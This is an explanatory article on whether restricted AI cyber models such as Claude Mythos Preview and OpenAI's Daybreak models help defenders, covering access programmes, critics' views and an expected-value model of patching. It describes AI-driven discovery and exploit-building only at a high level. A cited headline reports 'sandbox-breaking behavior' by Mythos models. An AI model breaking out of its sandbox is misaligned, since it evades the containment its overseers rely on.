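# Do restricted frontier AI models help cyber defenders, and how could anyone tell?

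## Restricted cyber models and how a software flaw gets fixed

A restricted cyber model is an AI model that its developer gives only to approved organisations or people because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release. Anthropic instead gave it to a group of technology companies and software maintainers through Project Glasswing. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives vetted defenders access to its own cyber models through its Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak programmes.

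Both companies argue in much the same way that defenders should have these models first, because a model that finds a flaw can help the owner repair it or help an intruder break in. In Anthropic's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected such models to favour defenders in the long run, but allowed that attackers might gain in the short term if AI companies were careless about release.

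The developer of a restricted model says that it is too dangerous to release and also valuable to the defenders the developer has picked, but outsiders cannot run the model to check either claim. Carlini and colleagues admitted this difficulty. When they wrote, software makers had not yet fixed over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Ee and Kraprayoon, AI policy researchers who favour this kind of managed access, also count the loss of transparency among its drawbacks in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026).

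Here, a restricted model's value means the harm from attacks that defenders prevent with it and would not have prevented with the best other tools available. Nearly all the evidence on restricted release comes from cybersecurity, where a defender's work can leave a public record in the form of a repaired program. Anthropic has also started to vet users for biology, but later and on a smaller scale.

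### From discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not permit. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses the vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit.

wolfSSL is an open-source library (code that anyone may read and reuse) that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Anthropic reported in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found a vulnerability in wolfSSL and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that devices use to recognise genuine websites. The attacker could then put up a fake bank site that looked legitimate to visitors.

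**Discovery.** Carlini and colleagues describe how Anthropic searched open-source code for flaws that spring. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. The model first ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then take different files, starting with the most promising. Each copy reads the code, looks for possible flaws, runs the program to test them, and reports either nothing or a bug with a demonstration exploit. A final copy checks whether the bug is real and worth attention.

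A harness (Carlini and colleagues call it a "scaffold") is the software that gives the model tools, divides its work and checks its output. Results depend on both the model and the harness, which makes models harder to compare. They also depend on the budget. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, the worst of which was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

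A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. In zero-day exploitation, attackers use a flaw on or before the day it is publicly disclosed, when their victims have no patch to install.

The next step is **triage**, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. For open-source findings, Anthropic or one of the outside security firms it works with reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and looks for an existing fix. People do this work, and it is slow, but skipping it would leave it to maintainers, many of them volunteers, who already receive a flood of poor AI-written bug reports.

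In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker before making the details public. Under the convention Anthropic follows, details become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. For a flaw found on 1 May, that means 30 July, or around 29 June if the patch is ready on 15 May.

**Patch.** The maintainer designs, tests and releases a correction. According to Anthropic's count in May, this took two weeks on average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports down. Rushing a patch is also risky, and Ee and Kraprayoon point to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024.

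**Public record.** A disclosed vulnerability normally receives a CVE, a public entry with a standard identifier (CVE-2026-5194 for the wolfSSL flaw). Some software makers patch flaws without publishing an advisory, so counting CVEs misses some fixes.

**Installation.** A patch protects users only after they install it. wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so each company must add the corrected version to its own software and get it to customers. Patches usually take weeks to months to be installed, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a Just Security policy analysis from the weeks after the Mythos announcement. Attacking machines that still lack the patch once the flaw is public is called n-day exploitation. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to these attacks and notes that attackers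 can use the patch itself to find the bug.

That delay matters for judging these models. Finding a flaw removes a danger if the fix is prompt, but it can make an attacker's job easier for a while if a patch is published and users are slow to install it.

### The access programmes, April to December 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside credits worth up to $100 million for running the model, pledged $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, and promised a public report within 90 days.

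By late May, Anthropic and its partners claimed to have found more than ten thousand serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including operators in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

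A week later the model itself changed. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members, as the successor to Mythos Preview. The two are the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request and pass cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Mythos 5 Anthropic lifted those cyber safeguards. Since June, then, what Anthropic restricts has been mostly the absence of a filter, and members pay less than half the price of Mythos Preview for a model that Anthropic calls comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. (A US government directive interrupted access to both models that month, and Anthropic later restored it.)

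Anthropic then widened access in steps. In August, it began to offer Mythos 5's cyber capabilities through security partners' products and through Claude Security, its own code-scanning tool (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). On 6 October, it opened a larger application scheme with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest one. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

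| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

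The newest model in the scheme is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced on 9 November. Claude Enterprise customers can also use it inside Claude Security without joining the scheme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

OpenAI was running Trusted Access for Cyber by the spring. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon described tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber and contrasted OpenAI's case for broad distribution with Anthropic's small cohort. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, from the same month, mentions a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for vetted users. OpenAI also uses a newer name, Daybreak. The link for joining Daybreak on the page for OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* leads to a Trusted Access for Cyber form, so the two programmes have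 at least that form in common.

Daybreak has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for offensive testing. OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have broken down that figure.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, refuses some cyber requests. On 5 November the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for authorised vulnerability research, and offered it first to selected Red customers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale, and plans to offer it to all approved Red customers. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government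 agencies and essential services with limited resources.

The two companies are therefore restricting somewhat different things. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra does not refuse. If so, defenders without access to GPT-6 Cyber lack a model that is both better trained and less filtered.

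### Who can see what

Anthropic, as the developer, has the most information. It can run its model without safeguards and knows every flaw its own staff have found. It can also see much of its partners' use, because since June it has required 30-day retention of traffic on Mythos-class models, though some organisations now have exemptions. In principle, those records could show how the model's use differs between defenders, but Anthropic has promised to use them only for safety purposes.

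An admitted partner can run the restricted model and a public one on its own code and compare the results. This is close to the comparison everyone else wants, but the partner has no duty to publish it. Glasswing also initially limited what members could share with outsiders. Anthropic loosened those rules in May amid pressure from lawmakers (Quartz, 2026).

Government evaluators come closest to an independent check. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks. According to Just Security, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing the model's defensive applications by the spring. The British institute and two other evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. These bodies can design their own tests, but the results do not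 show how a bank's engineers used a model in their daily work or how many of the bank's systems are safer as a result.

Defenders outside the programmes see patches and advisories when they come out. Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often lack the staff to use such a model even if a developer offers it. Defenders without access can still use Anthropic's generally available models, which the company says will review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts. It says the filters on these models mainly stop work such as building exploits.

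The public sees patches, CVE entries, benchmark scores and the totals that companies choose to announce. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents it keeps secret. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash and confirm that the company held that exact text in April. This guards fairly well against invented findings, but it cannot show that a public model, or a good engineer with older tools, would have missed the same flaw.

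The gap between insiders' and outsiders' access is smaller in December than it was in April. An independent researcher with a government identity document can now apply for Defense Access and may get an answer within two days. But that tier does not cover exploit development. Anthropic describes its uses as security work on one's own systems, bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure, and does not mention controlled comparisons between models. The researcher also would not get Mythos Preview, the model behind that spring's claims, because the scheme starts with Mythos 5.1.

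## Four views on whether defenders gain

Outsiders cannot run the restricted models, so the dispute over whether defenders gain has relied mostly on company reports, blog posts and counts of patched software. Anthropic and some of its partners believe the benefit is large and already visible. Several security specialists say nobody has shown this publicly. Stanislav Fort, who founded a company that finds flaws with a mix of models, credits most of the benefit to the software and experts around the model. OpenAI and others accept the benefit but object that too few defenders get it. Nearly all of them have money, work or reputation at stake.

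### Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks: fixing is now the limit

Anthropic argued in May that, until recently, software security was limited by how quickly people could find new flaws. It said Mythos Preview finds them so quickly that the slow part is now checking, reporting and patching them.

The case for restricted access needs three more premises. The first is that other AI companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. The second is that no company has safeguards good enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model if anyone can use it. Anthropic wrote this less than three weeks before it released the filtered Fable 5. The third is that Glasswing's partners maintain software that many other organisations run, so one repair protects people who never use the model. If all of this is right, the partners can use the time before a rival model appears to fix flaws that attackers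 would otherwise use that model to find.

The evidence is mostly testimony from partners. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6.

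One of Anthropic's examples involves fraud rather than bugs. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This is the only case in the update where Anthropic names a specific harm that was prevented, and Anthropic does not discuss whether a public model would have caught the fraud.

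Anthropic admits that Mythos Preview adds work to an overloaded system. But one would also expect a backlog if the model works.

The most detailed support comes from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and launch partner. Lee Klarich, its chief product and technology officer, wrote in the company's *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) in April that the new models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. The company then scanned more than 130 of its products. In the guide's May update, Klarich reported 26 CVEs in a month that would normally bring fewer than five, and patches for all the affected products that customers run themselves. He knew of no attacks using the flaws. AI models had found most of them, but the company was testing the public Claude Opus 4.7 alongside the restricted models, and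 Klarich did not say how many flaws each model found.

Klarich's April post called the models "extraordinarily capable", so any doubts he had were gone by then. His May update still reads a little as if he had recently been a sceptic. He recalls that the big question a few weeks earlier was "Are we overstating the model capabilities?", and says that more testing convinced him the capabilities were not overstated. He also gave organisations three to five months before AI-driven exploits started to become normal, a window that closed in mid-October at the latest.

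Both companies profit if readers agree with them. Anthropic sells the models and Claude Security, and in May it was planning a general release of models in the same class. Palo Alto Networks launched a paid service, Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense, in the same post that announced its first results. But Palo Alto Networks also announced five times its usual number of flaws in its own products. Security companies don't like making such announcements, so that figure is more credible than the general praise.

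### Schneier, Garrity and Stenberg: nobody has shown it

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, stated the doubt most briefly in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security. Anthropic had announced a great many findings, but maintainers had patched almost none of them, and Anthropic would not release the details that might explain why. Readers had to trust the company's account, which Schneier called "a big problem".

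This argument rests only on the principle that a company's totals are poor evidence when nobody else can check them, so it would apply even if Mythos Preview were a strong model. Schneier went further and wrote that the model's superiority at finding flaws is "just not true". He offered no comparison to support this, and a reader, Chris Drake, objected in the comments that nobody can say that yet without the missing data. Drake has a point, and Schneier's complaint about secrecy would be stronger if he had left that claim out.

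Anthropic answers the complaint by citing coordinated disclosure. That is a good reason to stay silent about a particular flaw for a few months, but it becomes weaker as the deadlines for reported flaws pass.

Patrick Garrity, who tracks vulnerabilities at the security-data company VulnCheck, reviewed Glasswing again when it was nearly five months old. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledgers were inconsistent with one another, that Claude rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did, and that only about a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. Garrity argues that the longer a finding takes to reach a maintainer, the more likely it is that someone else will discover and fix the flaw first, in which case the model has contributed nothing. He disputes Anthropic's bookkeeping more than its technology, and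 calls tools like Claude "incredibly valuable" for discovering vulnerabilities.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Through Glasswing, the Linux Foundation offered him access to Mythos Preview. He never received it, but someone else scanned curl with the model and sent him the report. It contained one vulnerability that his team accepted, and that vulnerability was minor. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the hype "was primarily marketing" and wrote that he saw no evidence of a clear step beyond earlier AI tools.

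He was careful to limit this to curl, where other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. That makes curl a poor place to look for large numbers of new flaws, but it also means that other companies' tools had found the easier ones first.

None of the three sells a rival model, but VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities matter, and Garrity's post ends with an advertisement for it. Schneier promotes nothing in his post, though as a public critic he has a reputation to protect. Support contracts fund Stenberg's full-time work on curl, and he would like more companies to buy them.

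Stenberg also has to read the reports that all these tools produce. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), written after a developers' meeting in late May, he said curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. He does not oppose Anthropic's tools in principle, and curl joined the company's scanning service for open-source software in the autumn, but by November, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he was wondering whether to stay.

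### Fort: the system matters more than the model

Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, which has been finding and patching flaws with AI since mid-2025. His argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* begins by dividing this work into picking out the suspicious parts of a large program, recognising the flaw, ruling out false alarms and writing a correct patch. Building an exploit is a further task, which defenders need to do less often.

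Fort then claims that a model's skill at one of these tasks predicts little about its skill at the others. Larger and more expensive models do not reliably perform better, and no single model is best at every task. If this is right, defenders gain more from choosing, directing and checking models well than from access to any one model.

Fort lists four things that affect the result: how intelligent a model is per token (a fragment of text, and the unit developers charge by), how many tokens a dollar buys, how fast the model produces them, and how much security expertise has gone into the harness and the organisation running it. Mythos Preview is very intelligent per token. A cheap model provides more tokens per dollar, so a defender can afford to run it on every file. Fort compares this to sending out a thousand adequate detectives instead of one brilliant detective who has to guess where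 to look.

Fort supports the argument with AISLE's own tests, in which small public models spotted flaws that Anthropic showcased, after testers gave them the relevant piece of code. He thinks Mythos Preview is almost certainly an outstanding model, but that Anthropic overstates how exclusive the model's abilities are.

Some Glasswing partners partly support him. Klarich says good results need a harness, threat intelligence and several models, because different models find different flaws. According to R&D World, Cloudflare found that simply pointing a capable model at a large body of code covers very little of it. In Cloudflare's eight-stage harness, about fifty searchers run in parallel, each looking for one class of attack, and a separate agent on a different model then tries to disprove what they report. Mozilla also regards the harness as the lasting asset, since a team that has one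 benefits from each better model.

Cloudflare's experience also counts somewhat against Fort's view. Its chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, valued Mythos Preview because its findings came with working demonstration code, so people spent far less time checking whether a bug was real. Fort treats exploit-building as something defenders can mostly do without, but a working exploit is about the best evidence that a flaw exists. If checking is now the slow step, as Anthropic claims, a model that supplies this evidence saves defenders time where they most need it. The thousand detectives may have the opposite effect, because they also produce many false reports, which the harness has to filter out before a person sees them. Fort agrees that the harness must do this.

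Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system that works with any developer's models, so his conclusion is also its sales pitch. But AISLE has found over 180 CVEs, validated by outsiders, across more than 30 projects, which shows at least that a company could do such work before Mythos Preview existed.

### R Street, OpenAI and Lawfare's contributors: too few defenders benefit

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, makes the bluntest case against restriction. It argues that software flaws exist whether or not anyone restricts a model, and that attackers will keep looking for them with whatever they have, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On this view, restriction does little to hold attackers back, but keeps a capable tool from every hospital, bank and utility that the developer has not picked.

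R Street also thinks defenders win when both sides have the same model. A bank can scan its own source code and fix a flaw permanently, while an attacker can only exploit flaws that haven't been fixed.

R Street argues that attackers lose little when they are denied access, citing AISLE's tests to show that public models already rival Mythos Preview at finding many flaws. But the excluded hospital can use those same public models, so by this reasoning it loses little either. R Street's argument requires that lacking the restricted model hurt defenders much more than attackers. That could be the case because a defender has to find every serious flaw while an attacker needs just one, which makes a slightly more thorough search worth more to the defender. R Street does not make this argument.

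It also objects to developers and regulators choosing who gets access. It argues that they tend to pick large, well-known firms, and that AI companies then spend money on lawyers and lobbyists that could have gone into better models. It proposes access on the open market instead, which fits the institute's general politics.

OpenAI wants wider access too, but with vetting. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rejects both unrestricted release and limiting such models to a small number of selected organisations. The second option fairly describes Glasswing at the time, though OpenAI did not name it. OpenAI argues that these capabilities spread quickly and that criminals can already do real harm with mid-tier models, so trusted defenders at every level need good tools fast. Small hospitals and water utilities that could not run such a model themselves would get help through security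 vendors and industry bodies.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI prefers to rely on identity checks and other objective criteria, with stricter vetting for more permissive models.

In practice, OpenAI's approach has been closer to Anthropic's than this suggests. The same post introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI gave first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as a limited preview, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

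OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, about ten times the number in Glasswing after its June expansion. But that total includes Daybreak's Blue tier, whose users get OpenAI's mainline models, so the two figures do not measure the same kind of access. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic for these customers. Its $1 billion subsidy programme may do real good, but it will also win the company business by bringing new users to its products.

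Ee and Kraprayoon, writing for the law and security site Lawfare, criticise both companies. They accept that restricted access gives defenders a head start, but they think neither company has a concrete plan for using that access to strengthen defences where the need is greatest. A water utility with access, for example, would still need staff it lacks and tools that do not disrupt the water supply. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which services come first, pay for tools that fit those services, and fund engineers to install them. R Street would presumably object to much of this.

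They also estimate that the head start will last roughly eight months, because open-weight models have tended to trail the leading ones by about that long. Counting from the Mythos announcement, it would end in early December.

Kraprayoon works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation where Ee also used to work. They proposed something very like Glasswing in a 2025 report, so they have an intellectual stake in its success, which gives some extra weight to their criticism of how the companies are carrying it out.

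### Which views can be true together

Only Schneier's flat denial directly contradicts Anthropic, though the tone of these positions suggests more conflict. The benefit can be real but still unproven. If Anthropic withholds details until users have installed the patches, there will be little public evidence for months, whether the model is a breakthrough or a modest improvement.

Anthropic, Garrity and Stenberg agree that people cannot keep up with the findings, but they differ on what this shows about the restricted model. In the curl up summary, Stenberg dates the flood of good reports at curl to around March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Other tools were therefore enough to find bugs faster than curl could fix them, so the backlog there cannot count as evidence for the restricted model.

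Anthropic also accepts part of Fort's argument. It says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, and that customers used the public Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Claude Security launched. But it claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them.

Fort and Anthropic could both be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team finds 10 serious flaws with a public model alone, 80 with the same model in a good harness, and 100 with the restricted model in that harness. Fort can truthfully say that the harness accounts for 70 of the 90 extra flaws, and Anthropic that its model found 20 more than the best alternative. The restricted model's defensive value comes only from those of the 20 that someone fixes and that attackers would have used.

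Fort's position is harder to reconcile with the complaint about exclusion, because the more public models can do, the less a defender loses by having only those. Ee and Kraprayoon can accept both, because they describe the utility as lacking staff and suitable tools as well as a model. But in that case, wider access alone would not help the utility much.

### The questions on which they part

1. What counts as a benefit? Anthropic and Klarich mostly count flaws found, and sometimes flaws fixed. Garrity gives little credit for a finding until it has reached a maintainer, and Fort's measure is whether maintainers accept the work. Apart from Anthropic's wire transfer, none of them counts attacks prevented.

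2. Are attack scores evidence of a benefit? Anthropic lists Mythos Preview's success in simulated network attacks and on exploit-building benchmarks alongside its partners' bug counts. Fort thinks that skill at exploits says little about the rest of a defender's work. R Street quotes a benchmark on which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and concludes that the public model is highly capable as well.

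3. Are the findings real, serious and fixed? Anthropic relies on outside firms that check a portion of them. Garrity and Stenberg give more weight to the verdicts of maintainers, who know what their software is supposed to do and are often less alarmed.

4. What does the restricted model add to a public one in a good harness? Since June this has partly been a question about filters, because Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 are the same model underneath. Fort expects the difference to matter little for most defensive work. Bourzikas's experience with demonstration code suggests that it could matter a good deal for checking.

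5. Do attackers lose anything? A repair costs them something only if they would have found and used that flaw, and it costs them less if another is easy to find. Anthropic and Klarich are counting on a head start of some months. R Street doubts that restriction provides one, and OpenAI thinks that attackers can already do plenty of harm with weaker models.

6. Who goes without, and would access help them? R Street thinks that it would. Ee and Kraprayoon think that access achieves little without people and tools to go with it, and by September OpenAI was also saying that defenders need training and support to use these models well.

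## What counts as defensive value: from a found flaw to a prevented attack

Anthropic counted ten thousand serious flaws found, and Mozilla counted 271 Firefox vulnerabilities fixed. A fix prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have found and exploited the flaw, and only on systems whose owners install it. Thomas Mosk (2026) starts from the same condition in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, where he compares exploitation at companies with and without Glasswing access.

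Suppose a model finds two flaws in a hospital's booking system, and the hospital patches both in February. A ransomware gang would have found the first flaw in March and used it to shut the hospital down. No attacker would ever have noticed the second. A count of flaws found would include both, even though only the first patch prevented any harm.

### The formula

Five quantities decide what a single flaw is worth to defenders:

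- p is the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw if defenders had left it alone.
- f is the chance that the software's maker fixes it before they do.
- u is the share of affected systems whose owners install the fix in time.
- h is the harm attackers would do with the flaw, in money or any other unit.
- e is the chance that disclosing the flaw prompts an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

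The harm that a fix can be expected to prevent is p·f·u·h, where p is the chance that attackers would use the flaw, f is the chance that the maker fixes it first, u is the share of systems that install the fix, and h is the harm an attack would cause. For example, if a flaw would cost its victims $10 million and attackers have a one in ten chance of using it, the expected loss is $1 million. If the maker has a 60% chance of fixing it first, the fix can be expected to save $600,000 if every system gets the update, or $420,000 if 70% do.

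Attackers can also study a published fix and go after owners who have not installed it, which adds an expected harm of f·e·(1 − u)·h. With e at 1%, that comes to $18,000 for the $10 million flaw, so the net saving is $402,000. Adding up over every flaw (the Σ sign means "sum of") gives:

Net value = Σ p·f·u·h − Σ f·e·(1 − u)·h

This total credits the model with everything defenders did with it, including flaws that a cheaper tool would have caught. The model's own contribution is therefore a difference between two totals:

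Model's contribution = net value with the model − net value with the best tool otherwise available

The formula leaves out some things that could change the answer. Attackers prefer flaws that do a lot of damage, so p and h tend to rise together, and multiplying their averages will understate the value of fixing the worst flaws. The formula also leaves out cases where details come out before a fix. When a 90-day deadline passes without a patch, publication exposes every affected system at once. And an attacker who loses one flaw may use another, in which case the fix helps only as much as switching hinders the attacker.

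### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented. A model finds 1,000 real flaws, each of which would cause one unit of harm if attackers used it. Makers fix 60% of them in time (f = 0.6). The table shows what happens when the other terms change.

| Case | p | u | e | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 21 | 1.8 | 19.2 |
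| Attackers more likely to use the flaws | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 84 | 1.8 | 82.2 |
| Every owner installs the fix | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Few owners install the fix | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 9 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Few install it, and exploits are easier to build | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 9 | 21 | −12 |

Raising p from 0.05 to 0.20 increases the result from about 19 units to about 82. Even perfect patching would increase it less. If makers fixed all 1,000 flaws and every owner installed every fix, the result at p = 0.05 would be 50 units.

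p is also the hardest term to observe. A software maker knows how many flaws it has fixed and can sometimes see how many customers have updated, but nobody has a record of the attacks that would have happened without the fixes. Two people could therefore accept every figure Anthropic has published and still reach estimates of the work's value that differ by a factor of four.

The sum is positive whenever p·u is greater than e·(1 − u). At the starting point, p only has to exceed about 0.004, so defenders gain on balance even if attackers would have ignored nearly all of the flaws. In the last row of the table, p has to exceed about 0.12.

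Using the same numbers, a restricted model could add little beyond what public tools provide. Suppose the best public tool would have found 800 of the 1,000 flaws. The other 200 are worth 3.8 units at p = 0.05 and 16.4 at p = 0.20. But flaws that only the restricted model can find are presumably hard for attackers to find too. If p for those 200 is 0.01, they are worth about half a unit.

Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on the premise that rivals will soon catch up. The more exclusive a model's findings are, the less likely an attacker without that model would have made them. Their defensive value comes mostly from preventing attacks by those who will have a similar model in a few months and by the few who can already find such flaws without one. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that governments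 have long been able to find or buy zero-days to use against well-defended targets (IAPS, 2026).

### Rescorla's objection

Security researchers argued about whether this sum is positive long before AI models could find flaws. In 2004, Eric Rescorla concluded in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the evidence did not show enough benefit to justify the effort.

Rescorla compared two ways a flaw can become public. If a well-meaning researcher finds it, the maker publishes a fix and a warning together, and attackers then target machines whose owners are slow to update. He called the cost of those attacks C_pub. If an attacker finds it instead, the attacker and associates exploit it quietly for a while, at a cost of C_priv. Eventually somebody notices, the maker publishes a fix, and the public attacks still follow.

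A researcher who discloses a flaw therefore brings about C_pub for certain. One who keeps quiet risks both costs, but only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw. With p_r as the chance of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if:

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

This test is hard to pass. If the public attacks would do 100 units of damage and the private ones 25, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 80%. Rescorla expected the private phase to do fairly little damage, because few attackers know of the flaw at that point and heavy use would reveal it.

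To estimate p_r, Rescorla looked at how fast people were finding flaws. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, the rate should fall as people find them, and each remaining flaw has a fair chance of being found next. If the number is practically unlimited, the rate stays flat and people are very unlikely to find the same flaw twice. He took his data from ICAT, a public database run by the US standards agency NIST, and had 1,391 vulnerabilities left after cleaning it.

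For individual versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, he found no reliable decline. The reading most favourable to disclosure gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, meaning that people would take that long to find half of them. Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, he noted, most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. If society discounts future harm by 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only when discovery by attackers does at least 12% more harm than discovery by researchers, and he doubted that it does.

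The formula above gives a more favorable result mainly because of e. Rescorla assumed that disclosure would certainly lead to public attacks, whereas the illustration gives them a 1% chance. If e were 0.5 at the starting point, finding flaws would help only if p exceeded 0.21. Rescorla also assumed that a fix would eventually follow no matter who found the flaw, which limits how much harm an early fix can prevent. If a victim's security team would have caught the attackers within a week, h should cover only that week.

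Rescorla limited his conclusion to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and said that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. He also accepted that the balance changes if a maker can fix a flaw without revealing it, for instance in a regular update. Makers of closed software may manage this, but open-source projects generally can't, since anyone can read the change. Developing Mythos Preview arguably falls under his exemption for research, but publishing thousands of ordinary bugs in open-source code, each with its patch, looks much more like the practice he was criticising.

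### How often two people find the same flaw

The quickest objection came from Thor Lancelot Simon (2004), who wrote on a cryptography mailing list that the bugs he found were correlated with those other people were likely to find, and that he had a lot of experience to support this. Rescorla replied the same day that the rate of independent rediscovery was an open question and needed more study.

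In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Andy Ozment of the University of Cambridge tried to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. He searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws credited to more than one person, then checked public reports or wrote to the finders to make sure they had not worked together. Of 182 credited vulnerabilities, 14 (7.7%) had been found independently by more than one person.

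That is probably an undercount. Microsoft usually produced a patch in less than three months, which left little time for a second person to find the same flaw, and it may not have credited everyone who did. Ozment also disputed the idea that the supply of flaws is unlimited. He traced flaws in OpenBSD 2.2 back through the project's code history, and two of the statistical models he tried suggested that the supply was shrinking. A later analysis with more data supported a decline, but a slower one that started later.

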